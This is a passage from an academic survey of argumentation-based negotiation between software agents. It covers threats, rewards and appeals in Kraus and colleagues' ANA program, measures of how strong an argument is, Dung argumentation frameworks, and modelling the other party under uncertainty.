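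An agent without memory also cannot recall a past promise. A counterexample may still help by providing information the agent has forgotten, although the agent might not believe a claim about its own past that it can't check.

Another type of agent is omniscient, which in this logic means that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. It may still not know many facts. A less capable agent might believe that its battery is nearly flat, and that drilling with a flat battery will damage the drill, without connecting the two beliefs. The program can use an appeal to self-interest to point out the connection. An omniscient agent has already made every such connection, so the program never uses this appeal on one.

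That restriction goes further than the paper's own discussion, which also recommends appeals to self-interest for agents whose beliefs are incomplete. In the mirror example, B could have reasoned perfectly and still not known that a screw would do. An appeal to self-interest can therefore help an agent that draws every inference but lacks relevant facts.

The choice of argument also depends on whether the agents are cooperative. If they share goals, a threat to obstruct the other agent may damage both. Agents in the same organisation might instead respond to appeals to fairness or authority, neither of which is among the six types. Kraus and colleagues see no point in talking about fairness to an agent that pursues only its own goals.

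### The union and the management

The paper works through one threat from management to a union, using the same dispute over wages and layoffs as PERSUADER. The union has been asking for a wage increase starting 1 December. On 1 October, management asks it to drop the request and says it will otherwise lay off employees to cover the cost.

In the terms of the threat rule, the requested action is not asking for the increase, and the threatened action is the layoffs. The union's goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ are higher wages and no unemployment. On 2 October, the union considers the threat with the following beliefs and preferences:

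- It prefers avoiding unemployment to getting the wage increase.
- It believes that if it asks for the increase, it will get it and the management will not save money. If it does not ask, there will be no increase and the management will save money.
- It believes that layoffs would cause unemployment.
- It believes that the management has the goal of saving money but not the goal of preserving jobs.

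The last belief makes the threat credible, because layoffs would not stop management from getting anything it wants. To prevent the layoffs, the union therefore intends not to ask for the increase, and it drops higher wages as a goal. It may still desire higher wages, and could make them a goal again if the situation changed.

If the union had preferred higher wages to jobs, it would have refused even if it was certain that layoffs would follow. It might also have refused if it had believed that management badly wanted to keep its workforce, because it could then have doubted the threat. Management therefore has to be right about both the union's priorities and the union's view of management. The example gives the union's beliefs but does not explain how management could have learned them.

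### Threats and warnings

PERSUADER's mediator uses much the same words about layoffs as the management, but the mediator has no power to lay anyone off. *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, by Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, distinguishes threats from warnings by who would bring about the bad consequence. A statement is a threat if the speaker would, and a warning if someone else or nature would. The paper distinguishes rewards from tips in the same way. It cites an experiment by the psychologists López-Rousseau and Ketelaar, in which a procedure based only on whether the consequence is good for the listener and whether the speaker controls it predicted 92 per cent of people's classifications.

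Kraus and colleagues make a similar distinction. In one of their examples, an agent tells another that insisting on doing a certain task will make the whole job late. They call this an appeal to self-interest rather than a threat because the speaker only explains a consequence. A listener needs to check only whether such a warning is accurate, but with a threat must also consider whether the speaker would carry it out.

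Amgoud and colleagues then use psychological experiments to define when a threat is strong. The speaker must be able to carry it out, and doing so must not harm the speaker. The punishment must also be in proportion to the offence:

$$|\text{harm to the listener}| - |\text{harm to the speaker from a refusal}| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold. Suppose that losing its camera would cost the camera robot 9, and going without the scan would cost the hand robot 3. With a threshold of 4, the difference of 6 makes the threat to the lens weak. A threat to withhold help worth 5 would pass this test. In one of the experiments, threatening to ground a child worked better than threatening to return all the child's presents to the store.

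Promised rewards do not have to be proportionate to be credible. People found a parent's promise of $100 for good behaviour just as credible as the promise of a cartoon. The 1998 rule suggests that to make a very strong threat, a persuader should attack a goal the persuadee values highly. A designer who follows this rule without checking proportion may produce threats that are not credible. But the experiments tested people, and a program may judge threats differently.

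### Weighing threats and rewards

The 1998 rules say when to send a threat but do not define how strong it is. Amgoud and Prade, in *Generation and evaluation of different types of arguments in negotiation*, therefore define a threat as an object that an agent can compare with others. The agent has a set of beliefs, a set of its own goals, and a set containing what it believes the other agent's goals to be. A threat consists of some of its beliefs, $H$, something it wants, $h$, and one of the goals it attributes to the other agent, $\varphi$, such that

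$$H \cup \{\neg h\} \vdash \neg\varphi.$$

The beliefs in $H$ imply that if the speaker does not get $h$, the listener will not get $\varphi$. They must be consistent with $\neg h$, and $H$ must contain only beliefs needed for the conclusion. For a reward, the first condition becomes $H \cup \{h\} \vdash \varphi$.

For example, a boss tells an employee to finish some work or do overtime. Here $h$ is finishing the work, $H$ is the belief that unfinished work will mean overtime, and $\varphi$ is the employee's goal of avoiding overtime. If the boss gives the belief a certainty of 1 and the goal an importance of 0.7, the force of the threat is the smaller number, 0.7.

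Amgoud and Prade fit the other 1998 arguments into the same scheme. They treat an appeal to self-interest as a reward that the speaker does not have to provide. They treat appeals to past promises, counterexamples and appeals to prevailing practice as ordinary explanations, whose conclusions follow from beliefs. The scheme also shows how a listener can attack each argument. For example, the employee could answer the boss's threat by showing that compulsory overtime is illegal, which would remove the belief that the threat depends on.

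If a threat's force is the smaller of its certainty and the importance of the goal it threatens, then on a scale from 0 to 5, a certain threat (5) to a minor goal (2) has the same force as an unlikely threat (2) to a vital goal (5). Many listeners would worry more about the vital goal. *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue* addresses this by letting the designer set a minimum value for certainty. With a minimum of 3, the unlikely threat has a force of 3, while the certain one still has a force of 2.

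In this model, the speaker calculates the force of a threat from the goals it attributes to the listener, but the listener calculates it from its own goals. If the speaker mistakenly threatens a goal the listener does not have, that goal has zero importance to the listener, and the threat has zero force.

In their main example, a colleague's illness has delayed some work, and a boss asks a worker to do overtime so that the company can avoid a penalty. The worker asks why, accepts the explanation, and proposes paid overtime. The boss refuses because of the extra cost. The worker then threatens to strike. A strike would make the work late and cost money, defeating both of the boss's goals, so the boss agrees to pay. The worker knows only that the boss does not want a strike, and the boss works out how it would affect those goals. The threat therefore succeeds with a very simple model of the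 listener. Their protocol allows the threat only after the boss has refused, which prevents agents from sending threats for no reason.

### Promises about the next negotiation

None of these models shows how much agents gain by using threats, promises and appeals. Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007) measured the gain from promises in *Negotiating using rewards*. They left out threats because these tend to damage relationships and the speaker may not carry them out. They left out appeals because these usually require both agents to represent beliefs and goals in the same way and reason by the same rules.

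In one model, two agents expect to negotiate twice, and a promise made in the first negotiation limits what one of them may ask for in the second. For example, a seller might persuade a buyer who prefers red cars to take a blue one by promising at least 10 per cent off next year's servicing. The buyer could also ask for such a promise. The agents negotiate over four issues, two of which matter more to one agent and two to the other. The second negotiation takes place only if the first succeeds.

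| Method | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Joint utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession tactics only | 547 | 87% | 1.84 |
| Concession tactics plus promises | 58 | 99% | 1.90 |
| Tactic designed around promises | 26 | 100% | 2.02 |

Ramchurn and colleagues report that the tactic designed around promises raised utility by 26 per cent when failed negotiations were counted. Among pairs that reached an agreement, the gain was about 10 per cent, and the rest came from reaching agreement more often. Promises also lost their value when the second negotiation was too far in the future. In one set of tests, the number of offers rose sharply once the delay exceeded three seconds, which was a long time for these agents.

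The agents needed only an idea of which issues mattered more to which side. They did not know each other's utility functions and had no model of each other's beliefs or intentions. But the protocol also committed agents to whatever they promised, so they could skip the hardest part of the 1998 rule for promises, which is judging whether a promise is credible.

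## How an agent judges an argument it receives

Ramchurn and colleagues' protocol held agents to their promises. Without such a protocol, an agent that receives a promise or a threat must decide for itself how seriously to take it. Kraus and colleagues built rules for that decision into a program, the Automated Negotiation Agent (ANA). They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

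Kraus and colleagues assume that agents may lie, so a message changes an agent's beliefs or intentions only after the agent has evaluated it.

### The agent's cycle

The designer gives each agent its initial beliefs, a list of desires with a number for the importance of each, and rules for every decision it will have to make. The program divides time into periods. In each period, an agent works as follows:

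1. It chooses its goals.
2. It plans how to achieve them, and the steps of the plan become its intentions.
3. It sorts these into intentions-to, which it can carry out itself, and intentions-that, which need another agent.
4. It carries out the intentions-to.
5. For an intention-that, it sends a request to an agent it believes able to help.
6. If that agent refuses, it works out which arguments it could use and repeats the request with one of them.
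7. It evaluates incoming messages, updates its beliefs, goals and intentions, and replies. Then it goes back to step 4.

If it runs out of arguments, it has to revise its intentions and perhaps its goals.

To choose goals, the agent lists every set of desires that do not conflict and takes the set with the highest total importance. It would choose a desire worth 20 over a conflicting one worth 16, but if that desire instead conflicted with two compatible desires worth 11 each, it would choose those two. This method is practical only for short lists, since 30 desires form more than a billion sets.

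As an exception to step 4, an agent holds back an action that it could use later in bargaining, even if it could do the action at once.

If an agent cannot infer a statement from its beliefs, it treats the statement as false. For example, if it has no record of another agent wanting a block in a certain place, it concludes that the other agent does not want it there. It may correct this conclusion later, when the other agent asks it to put the block there.

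### From the mildest argument to a threat

The agent constructs its arguments by simplified versions of the six rules in the previous section, and sends the mildest one available. If the other side refuses again, it moves up this scale:

1. an appeal to prevailing practice
2. a counterexample
3. an appeal to a past promise
4. an appeal to self-interest
5. a promise of a reward
6. a threat

Kraus and colleagues reason that a threat has the greatest immediate effect but can take a lot of resources to carry out, and that threats stop working if the agent does not carry them out. Appeals to precedents and past promises are less persuasive, but they require no resources and the agent can use them regularly. They put promises before threats because they believe that rewards encourage cooperation, which generally benefits everyone. They also cite a 1954 study of argumentative speeches to support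 starting with the weakest argument, but admit that the experimental evidence is inconclusive.

An agent that receives an argument can change what comes next, unlike a human audience listening to a speech. An opponent that knows the order in which ANA presents its arguments has a reason to refuse the first four, because the fifth will offer it something.

Each message carries only one argument. Arguments reveal information about the sender and may commit it to something, so an agent that sent all its arguments at once would often reveal or commit to more than it had to.

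### When the agent accepts a request

An agent that receives a request first checks whether it is able to perform the requested action, and then whether the action is possible in the current state of the world. If either check fails, the agent refuses and explains why. If both succeed, it uses up to three further measures.

The collision flag records whether the action would conflict with one of the agent's current goals. The convincing factor is a score for the argument. A request without an argument scores 0. An appeal to a past promise scores 1 if the agent finds the promise in its records, and 0 if it does not. Appeals to self-interest, counterexamples and appeals to prevailing practice each score 1 if the agent believes the argument, and 0 otherwise. The acceptance value compares the outcome of accepting with the outcome of refusing. It takes longer to compute because the agent has to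 make new plans, so it is used only when the other two measures are not enough to decide.

| | Convincing factor below 1 | Convincing factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with a current goal | Refuse | Compute the acceptance value |
| No conflict | Compute the acceptance value | Accept |

Threats and promises of rewards always require the full calculation. The program ensures this by giving them a factor of 1 when there is a conflict and a lower factor when there is none.

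Some arguments have a strange effect under these rules. Suppose the camera robot on Mars has no goal that conflicts with a long scan, but refuses because it calculates that the scan is not worth the effort. The hand robot then truthfully points out that another robot with the same goals once did such a scan. The convincing factor is now 1, so the camera robot accepts without calculating again, although the scan is as much work as before. When there is a conflict, the same precedent only makes the camera robot do the calculation, and does not change the result.

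### The acceptance value

To compute the acceptance value, the agent compares its plan if it accepts with its plan if it refuses. Let $L$ be the number of intentions in a plan, $H$ the number of those that need another agent's help, and $P$ the total importance of the goals that the plan achieves. The basic formula is

$$A = \left(\frac{L_{no}+1}{L_{yes}+1} + 2\,\frac{H_{no}+1}{H_{yes}+1}\right)\times\frac{P_{yes}+1}{P_{no}+1},$$

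where "yes" marks the plan if the agent accepts and "no" the plan if it refuses. The agent accepts if $A$ is above a threshold chosen by the designer. If accepting would make no difference to the agent, every fraction equals 1 and $A$ is 3, so a threshold of 3 is a natural starting point.

The help ratio counts double because persuading another agent takes time and may fail. The added 1s prevent division by zero. Kraus and colleagues say they found the exact form of their formulas by trial and error.

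For a threat, the agent also needs a plan for the case in which it refuses and the other side carries out the threat, marked "pun" for punishment. Let $q$ be the probability that the other side will do so. The agent replaces each quantity for refusing with its average over the two possibilities:

$$A = \left(\frac{L_{no}+q(L_{pun}-L_{no})+1}{L_{yes}+1} + 2\,\frac{H_{no}+q(H_{pun}-H_{no})+1}{H_{yes}+1}\right)\times\frac{P_{yes}+1}{P_{no}-q(P_{no}-P_{pun})+1}.$$

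Suppose the hand robot threatens to smash the camera robot's lens unless it does the scan. The camera robot works out these plans:

| Outcome | Intentions ($L$) | Needing help ($H$) | Value of goals ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does the scan | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| It refuses and keeps its lens | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| It refuses and loses its lens | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hand robot will carry out the threat, then

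$$A = \left(\frac{4.2}{5} + 2\times\frac{2.2}{2}\right)\times\frac{8}{9.4} \approx 2.59.$$

If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, then

$$A = \left(\frac{5}{5} + 2\times\frac{3}{2}\right)\times\frac{8}{7} \approx 4.57.$$

With a threshold of 3, the robot refuses in the first case and does the scan in the second. It switches from refusing to scanning when the probability $q$ reaches about 20 per cent. If it considered only the value of its goals, it would refuse until $q$ reached one third, because refusing is worth $9 - 6q$ on average and scanning is worth 7. It switches earlier because a broken lens would also mean a longer plan and more requests for help.

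That may be sensible, but the formula doesn't let the designer set how much an extra step counts compared with a lost goal. The 1s added in the formula also make the result depend on the units used to measure importance. If an agent would get 1 by accepting and 4 by refusing, the last fraction in the basic formula is 0.40. If the designer had multiplied every importance value by ten, the fraction would be 0.27, although the agent's preferences would be the same.

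### Judging whether the other side will keep its word

A promised reward can save the agent a step, so when the agent evaluates the promise, it reduces $L_{yes}$ by the other agent's reliability, a number between 0 and 1. With a reliability of 0.75, for example, a plan of four intentions counts as 3.25. If the agent could not do the promised action itself, it also reduces $H_{yes}$ by the same amount. The action does not have to be in the agent's plan. If a block is in the agent's way and the agent cannot move it, an offer to move it to any spot that clears the way is a reward.

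ANA estimates reliability as the percentage of past promises that the other agent has kept, and estimates $q$ similarly from that agent's record of threats. Both estimates are crude when there is little history. After a single promise, an agent's reliability is either 0 or 100 per cent, and before the first one it is undefined. A designer could avoid both problems by starting every agent with one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one. A newcomer's reliability would then be 50 per cent, and would rise to about 67 per cent after one kept promise.

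A listener that judges an agent's threats by its past record should count only the threats that met a refusal, because an agent normally carries out a threat only if the other side refuses. If an agent made ten threats and the other side gave in every time, it carried out none of them, and a listener that counted all ten would wrongly conclude that its threats are empty.

In the logic behind the program, the listener judges a threat by the other agent's motives. The program instead uses the agent's record of carrying out threats, which requires no model of its beliefs or goals. The record works well as long as the stakes stay similar, but an agent that has carried out several threats that did it little harm may still not carry out one that would ruin its own work. Only a listener that considers motives would notice the difference. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the program could use Roger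 Myerson's 1989 conditions for when a negotiator's statements are credible.

A persuader can use measures of an argument's strength, such as Amgoud and Prade's, to choose its arguments. Researchers have since added credibility to these measures. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) considers whether the listener thinks the sender will keep its word and whether the listener can achieve its goal. For example, a threat to keep a robot away from a site is weak if the robot could never have reached the site. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) also proposes using the sender's credibility and the status of the listener's goal, and applies credibility to threats.

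In the thesis *Calculating Rhetorical Arguments Strength and Their Utilization in Dialogues of Persuasive Negotiation*, Morveli-Espinoza (2018) proposes a model for calculating the strength of threats, rewards and appeals, and reports that it was more efficient in the number of negotiation cycles, arguments exchanged and agreements reached.

### A negotiation over four blocks

Kraus and colleagues demonstrate the program in the Blocks World, a standard test environment in which agents move blocks. Two agents have to share the work because each can move only two of the four blocks. The table shows the positions the agents want in the first period, with the importance of each position to Agent 1 in brackets.

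| Block | Starting position | Who can move it | Agent 1 wants it at | Agent 2 wants it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Agent 2 | 3 (15) | 3 |
| B | On top of A | Agent 1 | 2 (5) | 6 |
| C | 3 | Agent 1 | 4 (15) | 4 |
| D | On top of C | Agent 2 | 1 (15) | 1 |

They disagree only about block B. Agent 2 first asks Agent 1 to move it to position 6. Agent 1 moves it to position 2 instead and refuses the request. The agents then place the other three blocks through plain requests, because each request fits the other agent's plan.

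Agent 2 asks again for B to go to position 6, and Agent 1 refuses again, so Agent 2 needs an argument. With only two agents and no earlier promises, it has little history to appeal to, and moving B would not serve any of Agent 1's desires. Agent 2 therefore offers a reward, promising to move A to position 6 in the next period if Agent 1 moves B now.

Agent 2's favourite outcome for the next period is to have A at position 2, which is worth 20. If it keeps its promise, it can instead have A at 6 and B at 5, which is worth 16. It loses 4 in the next period but gains 5 now from having B where it wants it, for a net gain of 1.

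Agent 1 wants A at position 6 in the next period and cannot move it there itself. That desire is worth 25. Kraus and colleagues are inconsistent about what Agent 1 gives up in return. When they list its desires, having B at position 2 is worth 5, but when they explain why it accepts, they put the loss at 15. The deal pays either way, as the totals for the disputed positions over both periods show:

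| | No deal | Promise kept | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| Agent 1, if it gives up 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Agent 1, if it gives up 15 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

The inconsistency affects how much Agent 1 must trust Agent 2. If Agent 1 gives up 5, it gains on average if the chance that Agent 2 will keep its promise is above 20 per cent. If it gives up 15, the chance must be above 60 per cent. Agent 1 believes that Agent 2 will keep its promise, so it moves B to position 6.

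Agent 2 would do best to break its promise, and at first it does. At the start of the next period, it chooses its goals from its desires alone and moves A to position 2. Agent 1 asks it to move A to position 6, and Agent 2 refuses because this would conflict with its goal. Agent 1 then repeats the request and reminds Agent 2 of the promise. Agent 2 accepts, chooses the outcome worth 16 as its new goal, and moves A to position 6.

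The evaluation rules show what the reminder changed. Without an argument, a request that conflicts with a goal fails automatically. With the reminder, the convincing factor rises to 1 and Agent 2 has to compute the acceptance value. For an appeal to a past promise, it also adds its own reliability, $R$, which its designer has set. Agent 2 has already achieved its goal, so refusing would take no further steps, while accepting would take one, for which it needs no help. The result is

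$$A = \left(\frac{1}{2} + 2\times\frac{1}{1}\right)\times\frac{17}{21} + R \approx 2.02 + R.$$

With a threshold of 3, Agent 2 would keep its promise only if $R$ were at least 0.98, but with a threshold of 2 it would do so even if $R$ were zero. The agent's trustworthiness thus depends on two numbers that its designer chooses.

Kraus and colleagues suggest that in the first period Agent 2 could also have threatened to move D from position 1 to position 3 in the next period. Agent 1 wants D to stay where it is, a desire worth 25, and could not move it back. Carrying out the threat would not conflict with Agent 2's desires, since it has none about D in that period. If the threat had worked, Agent 2 would have had B at position 6 now and A at position 2 later, for a total of 25 instead of 21. Agent 1 would have given up B's position and got nothing in return. In this case, trying promises before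 threats leaves the persuader with 4 less and the other agent with 25 more.

### One scenario without a comparison

In the run, the agents plan, ask for help, find an argument, evaluate it and revise their goals, which shows that the parts of the program work together. The run includes only two of the six types of argument, the promise and the reminder. Kraus and colleagues describe how an agent could have used the other four in this scenario or a similar one, but one of their suggestions conflicts with their own rules. They say that Agent 1 could have supported its request to move D with an appeal to self-interest. The program does not allow that appeal to agents that draw every inference from their beliefs, and they had implemented only agents of that type.

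Kraus and colleagues did not compare ANA with agents that only exchange offers, and they did not try other formulas or other orders of argument. They left comparing different arguments to future research. Ramchurn and colleagues later compared the use of promises with ordinary concession tactics.

An agent that only exchanged offers might have found the same deal. Moving B now in return for moving A later is a trade across two issues, which is what the trade-off methods described earlier search for. Agent 2 would need to know, or learn from offers, that Agent 1 cares more about A's later position than about B's present one, but not what Agent 1 believes or intends.

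In the demonstration, Agent 2 did not have to learn even that much. Kraus and colleagues assume that each agent already has beliefs about what the other wants. The designer gives the program its beliefs about the other agent's type, and the program does not revise them. If Agent 2 had not known where Agent 1 would want A in the next period, it would have had no reason to consider this promise.

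## Choosing arguments when the listener's mind is uncertain

Kraus and colleagues' agents started out with beliefs about what the other side wanted. An agent selling a car to a new buyer, however, has only a partial idea of what the buyer knows and cares about, and must still choose arguments. It can look for arguments that would work whatever the buyer believes, or it can estimate how likely each possibility is and choose the arguments most likely to work. Both approaches usually build on a simple model of how arguments conflict.

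### Arguments and attacks

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung published a model called an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It leaves out the content of the arguments, so the rebutting and undercutting arguments in the picture-and-mirror example would both be recorded only as attacks.

Suppose a seller has three arguments in its framework:

- S: Buy this SUV, because it protects you well in a crash.
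- R: Tall cars roll over easily.
- E: This one has electronic stability control, which makes a rollover unlikely.

R attacks S, and E attacks R. Dung proposed several standards for which arguments an agent can reasonably accept together. One is the stable extension, a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that between them attack every argument outside the set. The only stable extension here is {S, E}. S and E do not attack each other, and E attacks R, the only other argument.

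A buyer that has never heard of stability control has a framework with only S and R. Its only stable extension is {R}, so it rejects S until someone tells it E. An argument that succeeds in the speaker's framework can also fail because the listener has an objection the speaker has not thought of, or because the two disagree about whether an objection counts. For example, a buyer that trusts crash tests more than general remarks about tall cars may know R and still not treat it as an attack on S.

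Some frameworks have several stable extensions. For example, "Prices will rise, so buy now" and "Prices will fall, so wait" attack each other, and each forms a stable extension on its own. A credulous agent accepts any argument that belongs to at least one stable extension, while a sceptical agent accepts only those that belong to all of them. A framework of three arguments, each attacking the next in a circle, has no stable extension.

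### A profile with gaps

Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2021), in *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles*, build a negotiating agent on these frameworks. Besides its own framework, the agent has a profile of the other side, which they call a control argumentation framework. The profile has three parts:

- The fixed part contains the arguments and attacks that the agent is sure the listener has.
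- The uncertain part covers what the agent is unsure about. It may not know whether the listener has a certain argument, or whether the listener counts one argument as an attack on another. It may also know that two arguments conflict without knowing which one the listener finds stronger.
- The control part contains arguments that the agent can choose to send in order to defeat the listener's objections.

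The agent uses its own framework to choose an offer and the listener's profile to choose an argument for it. In one example, a seller wants to sell an expensive SUV because of the high commission. The commission would not persuade the buyer, so the seller looks for a reason that would, such as safety, fast acceleration or the status of the brand.

Suppose our seller picks S. It is sure that the buyer has R, but not that the buyer thinks R attacks S. It also does not know whether the buyer has another objection, P, "I cannot pay the full price at once." The seller has two control arguments: E, which attacks R, and M, "You can pay in monthly instalments," which attacks P.

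The seller is uncertain about two things, and each has two possibilities, so there are four possible profiles. Dimopoulos and colleagues call each profile a completion. The buyer accepts S if nothing attacks it or if the seller has answered every attack.

| Seller adds to S | Profiles in which the buyer accepts S |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 4 |
| E | 2 of 4 |
| M | 2 of 4 |
| E and M | 4 of 4 |

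The seller therefore sends S together with E and M, and does not need to find out which profile is the true one.

Sometimes no set of control arguments works in every profile. The published algorithm then tries another supporting argument. When it has none left, it drops the offer and lets the other side propose. Dimopoulos and colleagues note that their solver could instead look for the control arguments that work in the most profiles, but they leave this to future work. *Possible Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) studies a weaker requirement, that the control arguments work in at least one profile.

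The cautious version can miss deals. If the seller could not offer instalments, it would give up on S, even though the buyer might have had the cash and accepted. Dimopoulos and colleagues seem to overlook this case in their proof that their agents reach an agreement whenever one is possible. The deal can still happen if the buyer proposes the SUV itself.

A refusal narrows the profile. Suppose the seller tries S with E alone, and the buyer refuses. The protocol requires the buyer to send the arguments behind its refusal, in this case P. The seller then moves P from the uncertain part to the fixed part. This eliminates two of the four profiles, and the seller needs M in both of the others. The formal rule for this step only moves items already in the uncertain part, so it would not add an objection the seller had never considered, such as that the SUV would not fit in the buyer's garage.

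The method can also persuade an agent to accept an offer that it could not have justified on its own. In the paper's worked example, two agents discuss a single offer. The first agent cannot propose it because its framework contains two unanswered objections. The second agent has answers to both objections. It is unsure about several features of the first agent's framework, which leaves eight possible profiles, but the answers work in all eight. It sends them with the offer, and the first agent accepts.

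### How often the agents agree

Dimopoulos and colleagues simulated more than 25,000 negotiations between pairs of agents with randomly generated frameworks. Each agent had 40 arguments, six of which supported offers. Each main experiment had 600 negotiations, 50 for each of 12 combinations of profile uncertainty and number of shared arguments.

Agents without control arguments agreed in at most 40 per cent of negotiations. In the first experiment with control arguments, they agreed in 55 to 82 per cent, depending on the number of offers and how many attacks the control arguments made. The two sets of tests covered different densities, where density is the share of all possible attacks that a framework contains. In a closer comparison, with density fixed at 15 per cent and four offers, agreement rose from 23 per cent without control arguments to 49 per cent when each agent had three that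 made few attacks, and to 78 per cent when each had six that made many.

These comparisons measure the value of having answers to objections. Dimopoulos and colleagues also measured the value of knowing the listener, by varying how uncertain the profiles were. Agents with full knowledge of each other agreed 88 per cent of the time. When half the arguments and half the attacks in each profile were uncertain, agreement fell to 29 per cent. The method itself may cause some of this fall, because an agent that has to cover more profiles will more often give up on an offer that the listener would have accepted.

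In these simulations, uncertainty about attacks did more damage than uncertainty about arguments, so knowing how a listener weighed arguments mattered more than knowing which ones it had. Agreement rose from 50 per cent when agents shared a quarter of their arguments to 85 per cent when they shared three quarters.

The design of the simulations favoured the method. Only other control arguments could attack a control argument, so the listener never had a ready answer to one. Listeners also added whatever they heard to their own frameworks without checking whether it was true. The profiles were incomplete but not wrong, because the program built each one from the listener's real framework. In a later set of tests, listeners had arguments missing from the profile, up to half as many as it contained. Agreement still ranged from 42 to 78 per cent. The paper reports no tests in which an agent was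 sure of something false about the listener, which is a common mistake in real negotiations.

Random frameworks may also differ from the arguments in real disputes. *ArgRE* (2026) suggests a source of more realistic frameworks. In this system, agents negotiate over conflicting requirements, and a language model then extracts the proposals, critiques and refinements from the log and turns them into a Dung framework. Researchers could use such frameworks to test whether control arguments help as much as they do in random ones.

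### Weighing the possibilities

A seller that prepares for every profile treats an unlikely objection the same as a likely one. This can be expensive if answering an objection costs money. Suppose the seller makes 1,000 euros on the SUV, but offering instalments would cost it 300. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the buyer cannot pay at once and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that the buyer counts R against S. A buyer that refuses will leave.

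| Seller adds to S | Chance of a sale | Profit from a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1,000 | 560 |
| E | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| M | 0.7 | 700 | 490 |
| E and M | 1 | 700 | 700 |

The seller does best by sending E alone, although it will lose one buyer in five. Sending both arguments guarantees a sale but earns 100 euros less on average. Sending both is better if the chance of a price objection exceeds 30 per cent. If a refusal did not end the talks, the seller would have even more reason to hold M back, because it could still offer instalments after the buyer objected to the price.

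The calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are accurate. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, by Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, estimates them from an agent's past conversations. In the paper's example, someone recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper, and later defends the chef's opinion by saying that the chef had won a national award. When another person cites the same newspaper article, the agent can infer that this person may also know about the award.

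The agent records such links between arguments that its past opponents used in the same line of dispute. The strength of the link from argument A to argument B is

$$w_{AB} = \frac{\text{number of agents that used A and then B}}{\text{number of agents that used A}}.$$

A new listener may have used several arguments that are linked to B. If it has used two, with link strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, the estimated probability that it knows B is $0.7 + 0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.82$. The estimates are poor at first. After a single conversation, every link has a strength of 1, because the only agent that used A also used B.

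Hadjinikolis and colleagues treat this calculation as too slow for listeners with many linked arguments, because the number of terms grows exponentially. They therefore estimate the answer by random sampling, and show that about 385 samples are enough to get within 0.05 of it with 95 per cent confidence. But they also assume that the links are independent, so the agent can get the exact answer quickly by multiplying the chances that each link fails and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, $1 - 0.3 \times 0.6$ also gives 0.82. Their experiments on random graphs test the accuracy of the sampling, but not whether the method correctly predicts what a real listener knows or whether an agent that uses it persuades more often.

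Even a good estimate covers only arguments that the agent has come across. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, address this with "virtual arguments", which the agent does not know but presumes to exist. A seller could use one to allow for the chance that a buyer has an objection to S that the seller cannot name. The paper's three models are also recursive, so an agent can represent what the listener believes about the agent's own knowledge, as the 1998 rule for threats requires. The simplest model has no probabilities, the second adds them, and the third adds virtual arguments. In the paper's simulations, the richer models improved an agent's performance.

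An agent also has to revise its model of the listener as the conversation goes on. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues*, compare ways of doing this and consider when such a model is useful.

### What the search costs

In the car example, the seller had to check four sets of control arguments against four profiles. Each added control argument doubles the number of sets, and each added uncertain argument doubles the number of profiles. In the most uncertain of Dimopoulos and colleagues' simulations, the agent faced at least 20 uncertain arguments, which allow more than a million combinations even without counting uncertain attacks.

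Dimopoulos and colleagues write the search as a logical formula and give it to a solver, which does not have to examine the profiles one at a time. In outline, the formula is

$$\exists\, C\;\; \forall\, \text{profiles}\;\; \exists\, \text{stable extension } X:\; S \in X.$$

There must be a set of control arguments $C$ such that, for every profile, there is a stable extension containing S after the agent adds $C$. This alternation of "there is" and "for every" makes the problem hard. Checking that a proposed $C$ works means considering every profile and finding a stable extension for each, whereas a computer can quickly check proposed solutions to many other difficult problems. The difficulty depends on which of Dung's standards the listener uses. Some versions have fast algorithms, while the hardest belong to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, two levels above the problems with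 quickly checkable solutions.

Even a simpler question can be hard, such as whether an argument could be acceptable in at least one profile. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) notes that under another of Dung's standards this question is NP-complete even when the agent knows exactly which arguments the listener has, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper studies a different way to influence an outcome, in which the agent controls which perspectives count in the evaluation, and therefore which attacks succeed, without adding any arguments. A seller might do something similar by getting a buyer to consider safety before cost.

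A full probability model of a listener assigns a number to every combination of arguments the listener might accept, so 13 arguments require 8,192 numbers. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) identifies a restricted class of models in which 13 numbers are enough, and which an agent can update quickly after each new argument. These models can represent fewer kinds of relationship between the listener's beliefs.

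An agent can also save work by resolving only the uncertainties that matter. If the buyer will accept S whether or not it has the cash, the seller has no reason to ask about money. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) establishes the exact computational complexity of identifying the uncertainties that matter for all but one of the common standards.

*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) considers when an agent can stop arguing because nothing the other side could still say would change the result. In its negotiation example, an agent with an uncertain model of its opponent sees early that it cannot win agreement to its favourite option, so it ends that debate and proposes its second choice. Without the model, it would have used one more argument that would also have ruled out its second choice.

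### Tests on people

A program that follows Dung's rules must accept S once E has defeated R, but a person may still reject it. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, therefore use Dung's frameworks only to record which arguments attack which. They predict a person's reaction from how strongly the person believes each argument and which concerns matter to that person.

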